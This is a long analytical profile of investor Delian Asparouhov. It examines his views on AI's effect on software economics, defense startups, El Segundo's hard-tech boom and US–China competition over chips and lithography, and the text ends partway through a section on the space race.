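# Delian Asparouhov on AI, American industry, defense technology and competition with China

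## Delian Asparouhov, El Segundo and the phrase "American dynamism"

Delian Asparouhov is a Bulgarian-born investor and entrepreneur. He is a partner at Founders Fund, the San Francisco venture capital firm that Peter Thiel started, and the president and co-founder of Varda Space Industries, which makes drugs in orbit and flies experiments for the US military. He also helped create the Hill and Valley Forum, a yearly Washington gathering of lawmakers and technology investors. He studied computer science but does not build AI models, and his views on AI carry weight because of his positions rather than any research. He has a say in where a fund with more than $11 billion in technology investments puts its money, and lawmakers who oversee military spending attend the forum.

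His parents, both mathematicians, left Sofia for doctoral programs at the California Institute of Technology. They arrived "with about $300 and me in a stroller," he recalled in The Salt Lake Tribune's *He graduated from West High, dropped out of MIT* (2024). The family later moved to Utah. He went on to MIT but dropped out after winning a Thiel Fellowship, a $100,000 award from Thiel's program for young people who skip college to start companies. He used the money to launch Nightingale, which made software to help diagnose autism, and eventually sold the company. It "went okay, not amazing," he said in The Bioinformatics CRO Podcast's *Episode 12 with Delian Asparouhov*, an interview from around 2021. Nightingale had revenue, but too little to raise a second round of venture money. He then spent about a year running growth at Teespring, an online merchandise seller, and two years at Khosla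 Ventures, another venture firm, where he was a principal according to RAISE Summit's *Delian Asparouhov*. He next joined Founders Fund, and by 2023 The Information was profiling him as a new partner. At both venture firms he focused on engineering-heavy companies, especially space companies, aiming to eventually start one himself.

Varda is that company, and its business depends on making drugs in weightlessness. On Earth, hot fluid rises and heavy molecules sink, and both movements disturb crystals as they form. Neither happens in orbit, so a manufacturer can control more precisely how a drug's molecules lock together. Researchers had known this for decades, but by Asparouhov's account the change came when launch prices fell. The value that weightlessness adds to a kilogram of product has to exceed the price of launching it, and he credited SpaceX's reusable rockets with lowering that price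 enough for very expensive products to qualify. In August 2023 he said in Newcomer's *Spaceman Explains to Earthman How Things Work (with Delian Asparouhov)* (2023) that launch cost $1.5 to $2 million per flight and that the business did not depend on further cuts.

In the earlier podcast he jokingly called Varda "the Foxconn for space," after the contract manufacturer that assembles Apple's phones, except that this one would be American made. He also gave a political reason for the venture. He argued that democracy and capitalism depend on unlimited growth, so that one person can gain without another losing, and he thought the United States would struggle to remain democratic and capitalist if it did not expand into space. He offered little evidence for this ambitious claim, but it shows that he tied industry to the health of the country early on, and that his reason was growth rather than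 rivalry with China.

Varda also attracted military money early. Around 2021, Asparouhov named the military among the likely buyers of what Varda would make, and in July 2023 a single payment on an Air Force contract exceeded all the company's costs for the month. Much of the attraction is the capsule itself, which re-enters the atmosphere at hypersonic speed (more than five times the speed of sound), so it can test heat shields and sensors for weapons as well as carry drugs home. The first capsule waited in orbit for a federal re-entry license until February 2024. By September 2026, Varda had flown six re-entry missions and planned more than a dozen over the following two years, according to *Varda Raises $251M Series D* (Feldscher, 2026). One of the six capsules, W-4, had burned up that May. The next two, W-8 and W-9, launched together on October 1 and landed in South Australia in November.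 W-8 carried heat-protection materials for a US military study, and W-9 carried a Defense Department payload for testing navigation in hypersonic flight. The Series D round valued Varda at $1.6 billion. Founders Fund took part in it, so Asparouhov has an interest in Varda both as its president and as a partner in one of its backers.

### Four terms that overlap

People who write about companies like Varda use four terms loosely, but the differences affect which beliefs can fairly be attributed to Asparouhov. "Hard tech" covers companies whose main product is a physical thing that is difficult to engineer, such as a spacecraft or a drone. "Defense tech" covers venture-funded companies that supply the military, whether they sell weapons, sensors, software or other equipment. "Reindustrialization" is the goal of rebuilding manufacturing capacity inside the United States. "American dynamism"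 is the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz's label for investing in companies that serve the US national interest. It is the broadest of the four terms, and the sectors the firm listed when it set out the practice in 2022 included aerospace, defense, manufacturing, education, housing and public safety.

Anduril Industries fits under all of them. It makes drones, missiles, robotic submarines and autonomous fighter jets, and in January 2026 the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom (2026) put its workforce at 7,000, roughly half of it in Southern California. Its five-million-square-foot weapons factory in Ohio makes it part of the reindustrialization story and earns it a place in a16z's *The American Dynamism 50* (2025), a list of companies the venture firm considers important in a conflict with China.

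Varda is clearly hard tech, but only part of its business is defense tech. It fits the idea of reindustrialization a little oddly, since it builds its capsules in California but the manufacturing it sells takes place in orbit. Air Space Intelligence, a Boston company on the same a16z list, sells AI software that simulates and plans complicated operations. Its platform affects more than a quarter of US air traffic and supports Defense Department missions. That makes it defense tech and an example of American dynamism, but it is not hard tech because it sells only software. Arc Boats, also on the list, is hard tech because its electric motorboats are hard to engineer, but it is not defense tech because it sells them to consumers for now.

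Katherine Boyle, a general partner at a16z, coined "American dynamism," according to the firm's *Katherine Boyle*. The firm first used the phrase in 2021, when it announced that she was joining, and left it largely undefined. Boyle supplied the argument in a January 2022 essay, writing that Washington and Silicon Valley "are going to have to become friends." *From Thesis to Meme to Fund* (Ulevitch and Boyle, 2025) recounts that by March 2025 the phrase had a $600 million fund attached to it. Boyle has since insisted, in an essay for a16z, that it was a strategy and never a "marketing gimmick." It could well be both, because a fund that invests under a patriotic name has a strategy and also a pitch to founders and officials that its competitors lack.

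Asparouhov works for one of those competitors, and the phrase does not appear to be his. Founders Fund's website biography, *Delian Asparouhov*, describes Varda's products and the forum's work on technology and national security without using it. When he spoke to the writer Joel Kotkin (2025) about the revival of aerospace, he used the expression "harder tech" and added that building spaceships takes people and cannot be left to AI. The two firms do have companies in common. Trae Stephens, one of Asparouhov's fellow partners, co-founded Anduril, and Boyle was an early investor in it. Varda also falls within the sectors a16z names, so a journalist can accurately describe the company as part of American dynamism. Attributing Boyle's thesis to Asparouhov, however, would require a dated statement in which he adopts it.

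### El Segundo

Varda is headquartered in El Segundo, a city of 17,000 people just south of Los Angeles International Airport. Asparouhov told Newcomer that the Space Force had offices on the same block and that Northrop Grumman and Raytheon, two large, established military contractors, were within a quarter of a mile. After signing the lease, he was frightened and nearly backed out, and he called Matt Grimm, Anduril's chief operating officer, to ask how anyone got comfortable spending so much each month on a building. Grimm told him to bet on the company succeeding.

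The neighbors are there for historical reasons. Howard Hughes founded Hughes Aircraft in 1932, and for much of the twentieth century Hughes, Northrop and McDonnell Douglas all had major operations in the South Bay, the stretch of coastal cities that includes El Segundo. Commercial Observer's *In Southern California, Aerospace and Defense Are Once Again Taking Off* also lists the Air Force's space center as an attraction. Military aerospace sales peaked in 1987 and fell by 32 percent in six years as the Cold War ended, according to RAND figures in The Markup's *Defense tech has unleashed a new weapons boom in Southern California* (2026), and Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman ended up with headquarters on the East Coast. Elon Musk started SpaceX in El Segundo in 2002. It outgrew the city and later moved its headquarters to Texas, but many of its engineers stayed and started companies.

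Estimates of the number of companies differ. In June 2025 Kotkin, a fellow in urban futures at Chapman University, counted around three dozen hard-tech firms in El Segundo, the largest concentration in the region. He also counted about 40 SpaceX spin-offs, spread over some 100 miles of coast down to San Diego. A year later the city's economic development corporation estimated that about 80 hard-tech and aerospace startups had opened in or moved to El Segundo within five years, as Hoye reported in *‘Launch Segundo’ showcases El Segundo’s small town character*. The larger number counts arrivals over a period, includes more kinds of company, and comes from an organization whose job is to attract business. The corporation also estimated 3,000 to 8,000 new jobs and $5 billion to $15 billion in capital, but ranges that wide are little better than guesses.

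Companies in Los Angeles County won about $15 billion in defense contracts in 2025, more than double the inflation-adjusted figure from ten years earlier, although The Markup found that most of the money still went to old contractors such as Boeing. Contracts in the congressional district that includes El Segundo grew by more than $3.3 billion. SpaceWERX, the Space Force's seed-funding arm, has its office in El Segundo and has awarded California businesses 380 contracts worth over $461 million since 2021. Its director says private investors see an award as a "demand signal," so a modest government contract can attract a much larger sum of venture capital.

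Three former SpaceX executives founded Castelion in 2022 to build cheap hypersonic missiles. It was valued at $13 billion by November 2026, according to Garfinkle's *China and Russia have hypersonic missiles* (2026). That May, it signed an agreement with the Defense Department to make 500 of the missiles. Aerospace and defense startups took 38 percent of all venture funding in Los Angeles in 2025, but people inside the boom expect a shakeout. Jai Malik, who runs the El Segundo parts maker Amca, says in the Los Angeles Business Journal's *Is L.A.'s Defense Boom Real?* (2026) that the military does not have enough demand for 10 or 20 startups selling to it directly. He expects most of the wins to go to Anduril and one or two others. El Segundo's mayor, Chris Pimentel, thinks many firms will turn to civilian products. Varda already has drug companies among its customers, so it would need to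 change less than a missile maker.

Reporters have been at least as interested in the culture as in the contracts. Kotkin described a place at ease with right-wing patriotism, where founders compete over who has the biggest flag. "There's a nationalist theme here," Tom Feldman, who runs a mining startup, told him. In April 2026, a reporter for the Deseret News (2026) attended a demonstration day held by Discipulus Ventures, a local fund that describes itself as dedicated to religion, patriotism and family. One founder there said it was critically important to him that his investors shared his Christian values. These founders call themselves "Gundo bros," and critics treat them as a political phenomenon.

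Jakob Diepenbrock, the 22-year-old who runs Discipulus, disagrees, saying those ideals matter because they drive founders to work hard on real problems. Pimentel defends the city in a similar way, calling its belief in local industry "agnostic of politics and agnostic of individual ideologies." They have a point if politics means party, since the district that includes El Segundo gave its Democratic congressman nearly 70 percent of the vote in 2024 and the contracts still came. But a fund that names religion and patriotism among its ideals has taken some kind of position, and companies that depend on military budgets have a stake in their size. It is unclear whether any of this describes Asparouhov. Kotkin quotes him only on engineering, the Deseret News does not mention him, and his address is poor evidence of his religion or party.

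### Sources for his views

Asparouhov has given his views on AI and industry in interviews, panels and posts on X, where he writes as @zebulgar, but not in a book or long essay. Recorded interviews are the best of these sources because they preserve his reasoning, the question that prompted it and the date of his forecasts. In the podcast from around 2021, for instance, he said he did not expect Intel and Nvidia to still lead in processors ten years later, a prediction that can be checked in about 2031.

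Transcripts of the recordings need more care. The Bioinformatics CRO Podcast warns that its transcripts may contain errors, and the automatic transcript of the Newcomer interview misspells Asparouhov's name as "Dalian Asperohav" and Anduril as "Anderl." Software that gets names wrong can also get a figure wrong or drop a "not," so close questions of wording have to be checked against the audio.

Summaries are even weaker sources. Asparouhov is a regular guest on TBPN, a technology talk show, and TBPN Digest's *Delian Asparouhov*, a third-party index, lists 20 interviews with him between February 2025 and March 2026. The index is useful for finding the day he discussed a subject, but its entries are paraphrases, and one of them, *Delian Asparouhov on Hill & Valley Forum* (2025), calls him a "general partner," a title that Founders Fund does not give him. Journalists also make mistakes. Kotkin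 calls him an MIT graduate and his company "Varda Aerospace." Neither mistake proves that the quotations beside it are inaccurate, but it would be unwise to rely heavily on any single word in them.

Asparouhov's remarks at the Hill and Valley Forum are public and easy to date, but he makes them as a host, before lawmakers whose budgets help pay for Varda's flights, and they are partly advocacy. His posts on X are his own words, published without an editor, but they are short and he can delete them.

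He also changes his mind between one medium and the next. In the summer of 2023 Varda engineers tried to reproduce LK-99, which Korean researchers had announced as a room-temperature superconductor. In the recorded interview with Newcomer he said there was "a decent likelihood" that Varda's sample contained something more interesting than ordinary magnetic iron. Soon afterwards he posted that the rocks had "floated due to iron impurities," so quoting only the interview would misrepresent his final view.

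## Where AI fits in his case for factories and defense startups

Asparouhov's case for factories begins with software, which he thinks AI will make a worse business. He made the argument in July 2024 in 20VC's *Twitter's Most Controversial VC Delian Asparouhov* (2024), a podcast interview with the investor Harry Stebbings. According to a machine-made summary, he said software is attractive because supplying one more customer costs almost nothing, but AI makes the product cheap to write as well. Two Stanford students could copy a program for plumbing firms in a weekend, so rivals multiply and the original company's profits erode. Investors who want exceptional returns then have to find companies that are slow and expensive to copy. He expected to find them in aerospace, defense, biotechnology and materials, where companies spend heavily on equipment and earn thin margins for years.

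The weakest step in Asparouhov's argument is the claim that copied code leads to lost profit, because customers pay for more than code. He conceded this for ServiceTitan, which sells software to tradespeople. He said the company's strength lay in its brand and distribution, like that of the luxury group LVMH. Alfred Lin of Sequoia Capital, another venture firm, thinks such cases are common. He told Schwartz (2026) that a general-purpose model cannot suit every industry's way of working, and that specialized AI companies will multiply as specialized software companies did.

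Anish Acharya, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, also thinks investors have sold off software too heavily, according to a16z's *Anish Acharya* (2026). But he says coding agents are making it cheaper for customers to switch suppliers, which supports Asparouhov's side. A company whose customers can leave easily has to keep its prices down, even if nobody has copied its product exactly.

By March 2025 Asparouhov was making a narrower claim, which allowed for software to stay profitable if one company dominates. OpenAI had just released a popular image generator, and he said on TBPN (2025) that about a hundred image startups were now irrelevant because OpenAI had the biggest brand and the best technology. He was optimistic about OpenAI and about tiny film crews using its tools, but not about the companies in between. He saw defense the same way, with Anduril at one end, the soldier at the other,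 and a "sloppy middle" of weaker startups between them.

### The debate with Everett Randle

He defended that position on August 15, 2025, in a TBPN debate with Everett Randle, a partner at the venture firm Kleiner Perkins and a former colleague at Founders Fund. Asparouhov often backs companies with a negative gross margin, meaning that the direct costs of delivering the product exceed its revenue. He argued that investors should care instead about the eventual EBITDA margin (profit before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortization, as a share of revenue). He thinks this margin depends mostly on how close the company comes to a monopoly.

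His example was Hadrian, which machines metal parts for aerospace and defense companies. It lost money on each sale at first. But only 10 or 15 customers matter in its market, and once it delivered for them, it needed few salespeople. Rippling, a personnel software company that Randle backed while at Founders Fund, had a high gross margin from the start but has to keep spending to win customers. Asparouhov acknowledged that both investments have done well.

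Randle measures companies by return on invested capital, which is yearly operating profit divided by the money tied up in the business. He also asks how much money a company can invest at a high return, and for how long. He said physical businesses such as the retailer Costco can pass that test, but digital products can grow faster and more easily gain network effects, in which each new user can make a marketplace such as Uber or Airbnb more useful to the others.

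The choice of measure matters a lot for factories because EBITDA leaves out the wear on machines. Suppose a manufacturer has $100 million in sales, a 60 percent EBITDA margin and $500 million of equipment that lasts ten years. It earns $60 million before depreciation and $10 million after it, a return of 2 percent on the equipment. A software company with the same sales, a 40 percent margin, $100 million invested and almost no depreciation earns a return of about 40 percent. In this invented example, the manufacturer does better by Asparouhov's measure, EBITDA margin, and far worse by Randle's, return on invested capital. During the debate, Randle offered to give $5,000 to charity if Asparouhov could recite the formula for return on invested capital, but Asparouhov didn't take up the offer.

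They also disagreed about which AI companies would profit. Asparouhov said that companies training the most advanced models were growing faster than application-layer companies, which sell products built on other companies' models. He argued that customers who pay thousands of dollars a month want the best model available, so its maker can charge more. Randle answered that much of the growth came from ChatGPT, which is itself an application, and that most users would not notice if OpenAI swapped in a different model.

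The Information has reported that Anthropic and OpenAI's combined share of AI startup revenue rose to 89 percent. That supports Asparouhov's claim about who is getting the money, but it can't settle the argument, because both companies' revenue includes their own applications. I think Randle made the stronger argument about the definition, and Asparouhov made the stronger one about the practical question for an investor choosing between OpenAI and a startup that pays to use OpenAI's models.

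### What happens to a dollar

In another interview that month, the host gave Asparouhov an example from a group chat. A user pays an AI application $1. The application pays a model company $5, the model company pays a cloud provider $7, and the cloud provider pays a chipmaker $13. Asparouhov agreed with the overall picture. He said the cash was ending up with Nvidia, data center operators and energy suppliers, while application companies captured almost none of it.

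The last link in the chain exaggerates the losses. A cloud provider uses a chip for several years, so it can spend $13 on chips in a year when it collects $7 and still come out ahead. The first link is a real problem if the numbers are right, since the application's gross margin is minus 400 percent. The host hoped for rescue from falling model costs and recalled a drop of about 20-fold around the release of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese lab. The effect depends on what happens to usage and prices in the meantime:

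| Case | Revenue | Model cost | Gross margin |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Original example | $1.00 | $5.00 | −400% |
| Costs fall 20-fold | $1.00 | $0.25 | 75% |
| Costs fall 20-fold, usage rises fivefold for the same fee | $1.00 | $1.25 | −25% |
| Costs fall 20-fold, rivals force the price down to 30 cents | $0.30 | $0.25 | 17% |

The research group Epoch AI (2026) estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score drops about 13-fold a year. At that rate, the application in the example would break even after seven or eight months and reach the 75 percent margin after about 14. For an application that needs only the quality available in August 2025, work that cost $5 then would now cost less than 20 cents.

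That isn't enough for many applications. Randle pointed out in the debate that prices for the most advanced models were falling much more slowly than prices for older ones. He told investors to ask how much of a product needs the best model, and whether customers will pay more than the model costs. The last row of the table is closer to Asparouhov's worry. Cheaper models also reduce costs for imitators, so an application under less pressure from its suppliers may still be exposed to competitors.

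Randle's best hope for AI applications was that companies would pay for them from their wage budgets. He said some employers were already spending about a tenth of a developer's full cost on coding tools, far more than software companies usually collect per worker.

### Railroads, fiber and data centers

Asparouhov also said that, as a share of the economy, no single industry had attracted as much investment as AI since the fiber-optic rollout of the late 1990s, and before that the railroads. The host, speaking from memory, gave rough figures of almost 9 percent of GDP for railroads, 1.2 percent for fiber and 1.3 percent for AI.

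Asparouhov was struck by where the money for data centers came from. Railroad and fiber companies needed revenue from their new lines to keep building, but Meta paid for data centers with revenue from advertising, Amazon from its marketplace and Microsoft from business software. Among the big spenders, only the model companies depended on AI revenue. He concluded that the spending could last much longer than in earlier booms, even if it was a bubble.

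This is a good reason to expect a long boom, but not a profitable one. Some of the money was borrowed. He described banks lending cheaply against physical assets because another company would take over the data center and its chips if the borrower failed. That works when one borrower fails, but if many fail together, the lenders will all be selling used chips at the same time.

The fiber boom also fits his wider thesis less well than he suggested. He used the glassmaker Corning to show how long a recovery can take. The company needed about 24 years to regain its peak market value, and by then most of that value had little to do with fiber. Corning made a physical product that was hard to engineer, but its shareholders still lost a lot of money when customers stopped ordering.

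### "This can't be done with AI"

In June 2025 Asparouhov told Kotkin that aerospace was having a renaissance and that "this can't be done with AI — you need people to build spaceships." In the August debate he similarly argued that two Stanford graduates with $100 million could probably copy a video-captioning app, but that even with $200 million they could not build satellites, re-entry vehicles and bioreactors that survive in space by asking ChatGPT how. One of the hosts reminded him that the startup program Y Combinator had already backed a company resembling Varda.

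Robots have improved since then. Google DeepMind (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, reported that a humanoid running its models had picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96 percent success. That is impressive for packing parts, but ten such steps in a row would all succeed only about two times in three. General-purpose language models are further behind. The best of them succeeded in 61 of 100 test episodes with a simulated humanoid, according to the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) in *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*

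Office work around the factory is changing as well. In a transcript on StationLM, Matt Grimm of Anduril said that turning a computer design into instructions for the factory floor used to take 12 hours and now takes 90 minutes. He was discussing automation, and the figure does not show how much of the saving came from AI. Asparouhov was right that people still build spaceships, but "can't be done with AI" is too strong if it means AI has no useful part in the work.

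The remark would contradict a promise that AI will run America's new factories, but his economic argument doesn't depend on AI doing so. He argues that AI makes software a worse investment and creates demand for chips, buildings and power. Both can happen while people do all the assembly.

A more serious difficulty is that the same argument could apply to hardware. If AI gets good at engineering, it will lower the cost of copying a valve or a capsule, just as it lowered the cost of copying software for plumbers. A competitor would still need machines, licenses and test flights, which take years and a lot of money. So hardware companies would keep some protection, but less of it would come from knowing how to build their products.

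### Defense startups and the forecast of a shakeout

Asparouhov is more critical of defense startups than his reputation might suggest. In the March 2025 interview he divided their history into phases. From about 2003 to 2015, a founder had to be a billionaire and sue the government, as SpaceX and Palantir did to win contracts. Then being a billionaire was enough, and Palmer Luckey started Anduril. From 2020 to 2022 it was enough to be friends with a billionaire, and Asparouhov put himself in this group. He joked that investors then extended the trend by giving high school students $100 million.

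Money was scarce in the early years partly because many venture funds had promised in their contracts with backers not to invest in gambling, pornography or defense. One of the hosts said that Trae Stephens got Founders Fund's backers to drop the restriction before the firm invested in Anduril. Asparouhov thought some backers of other funds would probably restore the ban within a decade, after inexperienced investors had lost their money.

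He said 50 to 60 percent of the field would "have to die off or get acquired for pennies on a dollar" within "the next year or two." Investors were giving $100 million to companies whose hardware kept failing, and they treated fast hiring as a sign of success. Easy money also scattered talent, because engineers who might once have joined one strong company could each raise money for their own. When he considers an investment, he walks the factory floor and questions the technicians and engineers, which he said many of the new investors were incapable of doing.

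The forecast runs to March 2027, so it is too early to judge. Most of the visible evidence concerns winners such as the missile maker Castelion, and in 2026 Jai Malik of Amca was still talking about a future shakeout. But rising valuations for the leading companies don't contradict Asparouhov's forecast, since he expected a few companies to take most of the business. A fair test would be to list the defense startups that had raised venture money by March 2025, then count how many closed or were sold cheaply. He never defined "this field", and the percentage could change a lot depending on whether the list included companies like Varda that also sell to civilians.

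He also warned that Washington had frozen the budget for newcomers. Congress had passed a continuing resolution, a law that carries the previous year's spending forward and normally prevents the military from starting new programs. He first said no new programs would start, then admitted that this was "a bit hyperbolic" and that some might go ahead. His critics pointed to provisions that let officials move money between programs. He replied that the law's wording mattered less than how the military and Congress would interpret it.

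That was a reasonable answer. He also argued, less convincingly, that nobody closing the biggest contracts at SpaceX, Anduril or Palantir had disagreed with him. Those companies had little reason to complain, because they already had contracts and a freeze would hurt their smaller rivals most.

The warning has only partly held up. The old contractors still dominate defense spending in Los Angeles County, which fits his view of who gets paid when budgets are tight, but Castelion's missile agreement shows that a young company could still win a large order.

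His argument about the quality of military revenue was stronger. In the August debate he said investors should value a program of record, which has its own continuing line in the defense budget, very differently from even a $50 million small-business research award. A startup can win such an award and never get a second order. He had recently seen investors value one hardware company at 100 times its annual revenue.

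### His own investments, and who profits

*LIVE FROM VARDA* (O'Shea, 2025) lists Ramp, Sword Health, Varda and Hadrian among Asparouhov's early-stage investments. Varda and Hadrian fit his argument about factories, but Ramp sells corporate cards and expense software, and Sword Health provides physical therapy through digital tools. Ramp was worth $13 billion in March 2025 and Sword Health $3 billion, so some of his best results have come from outside heavy industry. Ramp also sponsors TBPN, where he makes much of his case against software.

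Hadrian is the clearest example of what he says he wants. He backed it at the seed stage, waited through years of losses and invested again once its finances began to improve, according to TBPN Digest's *Delian Asparouhov on holiday term sheets, defense manufacturing unicorns* (2026). A round led by the asset manager T. Rowe Price then valued it at $1.6 billion. The digest, a machine-made summary, describes Hadrian's metal cutting as automated, but that is not the same as AI, since factories have used computer-controlled cutting machines for decades. Hadrian's success is therefore evidence for investing in manufacturing, but not yet evidence that AI is reviving it.

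Its customers include rocket and drone makers that Founders Fund also owns stakes in. The fund can therefore profit twice from a larger defense budget, through the company that sells the drone and through the one that cuts its parts. Critics of defense investors worry when the people who warn of a threat also own the companies that sell the response. Kotkin, who is sympathetic to the industry and saw no conflict between patriotism and profit, wrote that waving the flag "can be lucrative indeed" and counted $52 billion of private capital in the top 100 defense startups.

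Susannah Glickman, a historian at Stony Brook University, was harsher, telling Lawfare that defense technology firms had benefited from American industrial policy and were now undermining it for short-term profit. Her criticism is of the industry, and it doesn't obviously apply to Asparouhov, an investor who wants more federal support for manufacturing.

Asparouhov came closest to a reply in the August debate, when a host asked whether venture capitalists had a moral duty to rebuild American industry. He said his first job was to earn returns for the fund's backers, and that he tried not to "overly moralize" when choosing investments. But he said moral considerations did guide his policy work in Washington, and that they could end up affecting returns.

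The answer is candid and shows that he doesn't present his investments as charity. It does little to address the conflict of interest, because that conflict arises in Washington. His forecast that half the field would fail suggests he doesn't simply promote the sector, although a shakeout would also remove competitors to companies his firm owns. Later in the debate, the hosts asked whether he minded the government taking stakes in companies, as it was considering with Intel. He said he was all for it if "Trump Capital" wanted to push up the valuations of reindustrialization companies, because the money would be cheap.

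## What he means by competition with China

Asparouhov spoke for about three and a half minutes at the opening of the Hill and Valley Forum on April 30, 2025. The podcast listing for Helberg, Asparouhov and Garrett (2025), *Hill & Valley 2025 Opening Remarks*, gives his subject as American technological advantages and the challenge from adversaries, "particularly China." The day before, he had told reporters that China was close behind the United States in several technology sectors, including aerospace (The Washington Times, 2025).

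Competition with China covers several different contests, though David Friedberg, a host of the All-In podcast who also spoke at the forum, joked to TBPN (2025) that every session had the same topic: American leadership, American strength and "China bad." The United States and China compete over AI models, the chips that run them and how widely people use AI, as well as in manufacturing, weapons and space. A country can lead in one of these and not another. It can train the best AI models, for example, and still depend on a rival for magnets. Asparouhov has said most about chips and space. He has discussed manufacturing mainly by talking about particular materials, and AI models mainly by expressing doubts about national AI programs. He has said much less about which country is adopting AI faster or has better weapons, even though Varda flies experiments for the US military.

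### Chips and the Dutch supplier

He gave his fullest account of the rivalry on TBPN on April 17, 2025, about two weeks after President Trump announced sweeping tariffs. He compared the tariffs to a military exercise, because they previewed what China would do in a war over Taiwan. China had already responded to the tariffs by restricting exports of rare earth minerals, but he thought people should pay more attention to semiconductors.

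He divided that industry into companies that design chips (such as Apple), foundries that manufacture them (such as Taiwan's TSMC), and toolmakers that supply the foundries. The most important tool is the lithography machine, which uses light to print a circuit pattern on a silicon wafer. Only ASML, a Dutch company, sells machines that use extreme ultraviolet light. To produce this light, which has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometers, the machines fire a laser at droplets of molten tin.

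The wavelength matters because it limits how small a feature the machine can print:

smallest feature = k × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the optics collect, and k stands for everything else in the process. According to slides from xLight, an American company developing a new light source, the current limit is 9.5 nanometers. If nothing else changed, light of 4.5 nanometers would print features a third of that size, about 3.2 nanometers. The older deep ultraviolet machines use 193-nanometer light, so factories need several exposures to print a very fine pattern, which is slow and expensive.

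US export controls on chipmaking depend on ASML, a foreign company. Washington can fine Nvidia for illegal sales to China, but Asparouhov said "we just don't have leverage" over ASML. If the United States threatened the company, he reasoned, it could stop selling to American factories and keep supplying Taiwan, its biggest customer.

He underrated American influence. ASML's most advanced machines use light sources that the company makes in San Diego, and US pressure helped persuade the Dutch government to keep those machines out of China. The bigger gap in the restrictions is older equipment. According to *Selling the Forges of the Future*, a report by the House Select Committee on the CCP, the Netherlands has denied China extreme ultraviolet machines, but toolmakers have kept selling China vast quantities of other highly capable equipment, including ASML's deep ultraviolet machines.

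Asparouhov was worried by news that Chinese researchers were working on a synchrotron, a ring-shaped particle accelerator, as a light source for lithography. The accelerator drives electrons to nearly the speed of light, and magnets bend their path, which makes them give off light. Engineers can tune the wavelength by changing the electrons' energy. If China could print advanced chips this way, it could take Taiwan without fearing the loss of ASML's machines. Asparouhov said only that the Chinese had "claimed" to have started demonstrating the method.

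Chipmakers long dismissed the idea of using an accelerator as one large light source shared by several machines, according to the American Physical Society's *2024 Newsletter*, because space around a cleanroom is scarce and the industry is wary of radical changes. They studied the idea seriously after 2013, when ASML's own light source was running late. China has more reason to accept a bulky accelerator because it can't buy the alternative.

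In the most detailed account of China's progress, Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen, including former ASML engineers, had taken a different route and built a prototype lithography machine by reverse-engineering ASML's. The prototype produced extreme ultraviolet light but had not yet made a working chip. The government was aiming for working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

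China still depends on imported lithography machines. The American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole*, from April 2026, recommends a presumption against any lithography sales to China and limits on ASML's servicing of machines already in Chinese factories. Limiting service would achieve little if those factories could keep the machines running without ASML. The institute also counts memory and the packaging of finished AI chips as bottlenecks, so even a complete Chinese lithography machine would solve only part of the problem.

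### The accelerator program he proposed

In response, Asparouhov suggested an American accelerator program that would turn the Stanford linear accelerator into a center for lithography and build a foundry around it. He would give the program about 10 percent of whatever the government spends on bringing foundries back to the United States. He named no dollar figure, but 10 percent of the $39 billion that the CHIPS Act of 2022 set aside for semiconductor manufacturing would be $3.9 billion.

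When one of the hosts raised Solyndra, the solar company that failed after receiving a $535 million federal loan guarantee, Asparouhov replied that governments can support an industry in two ways. They can guarantee demand and let companies choose the technology, as NASA does when it buys deliveries to the moon without specifying the lander. Or they can bet on one technology that no private company would develop alone, as with nuclear weapons. He generally preferred guaranteeing demand, and wanted the government to do so for lithium by buying from any American refiner at a fixed price. He thought lithography was an exception because he saw only one credible alternative to ASML's method.

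He conceded that the accelerator might be another Solyndra, or a fearful copy of a Chinese project. His proposal also leaves out some of the engineering. An accelerator would replace a lithography machine's light source, but the machine also needs extremely precise mirrors, masks and moving stages, which ASML and its suppliers have spent decades learning to make.

The government has since made a similar but smaller bet on xLight, becoming its second-largest shareholder, according to the listing for StrictlyVC's *X-Light's Nicholas Kelez and Pat Gelsinger on government-backed chips*. The Commerce Department had announced up to $150 million for the company in December 2025, about 4 percent of the $3.9 billion above. xLight wants to feed light from a particle accelerator into ASML's machines. That could make the machines more productive, but the United States would still depend on ASML, a Dutch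 company, to supply them.

Substrate, another American startup, does want to replace ASML, using X-rays from a particle accelerator. It raised $100 million at a valuation of $1 billion. G. Dan Hutcheson of the research firm TechInsights was scathing in *Substrate X-Ray Lithography* (2025), marveling at the press coverage for a secretive company with no product for sale. Asparouhov's firm, Founders Fund, is an investor in Substrate, so it could profit from the kind of program he called for. He didn't mention Substrate in the April interview, when the company was still operating in secret.

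Asparouhov said the United States produces many of the raw materials for magnets, but China does the final refining. He had looked at the supply chain for a possible investment and found the refining fairly easy to copy. It stayed in China because the usual process releases poison into the environment, which China tolerates and Americans don't want, and a cleaner process might cost ten times as much.

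### National AI programs and open-weight models

Many governments want "sovereign AI," meaning data centers on their own soil and models trained at home. Asparouhov thinks most of these efforts are misguided. In an interview on July 16, 2025, according to TBPN Digest, he argued that a domestic model achieves little if a country's citizens use ChatGPT anyway. He gave the example of Mistral, the French AI company, which he said had quietly stopped competing with OpenAI and become closer to a consultant, installing AI at companies such as Airbus at the direction of the French government.

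He made an exception for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A developer in another country who builds on one also takes on some of its maker's values. He pointed to DeepSeek's model, which would not acknowledge the Tiananmen Square massacre. On this view, a free Chinese model can spread Chinese censorship through products built in other countries.

Retraining can remove the censorship. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released a version of DeepSeek's R1 model that it had retrained to answer the censored questions. Most developers won't go to that trouble, though, so the original maker's choices still matter.

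His argument about data centers is weaker because he treats national AI as a contest for consumers. A government may want its own computers for other reasons, for example to keep military data at home or to protect its hospitals if a foreign supplier cuts off service. Mistral could still be useful to France for these purposes even if every French chatbot user chose OpenAI.

### The Ming fleet and the moon

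Asparouhov explains the space race with a story from the fifteenth century. China's Ming dynasty built enormous ships and sent them as far as Africa. As he told it in the April interview, the ships brought back elephants and gems for the emperor, who eventually decided the voyages had no economic value and ended them. The Portuguese instead sent small merchant fleets, which set up a trading post, made it profitable and then moved about 50 miles farther along the coast. Portugal became the world's leading naval power.

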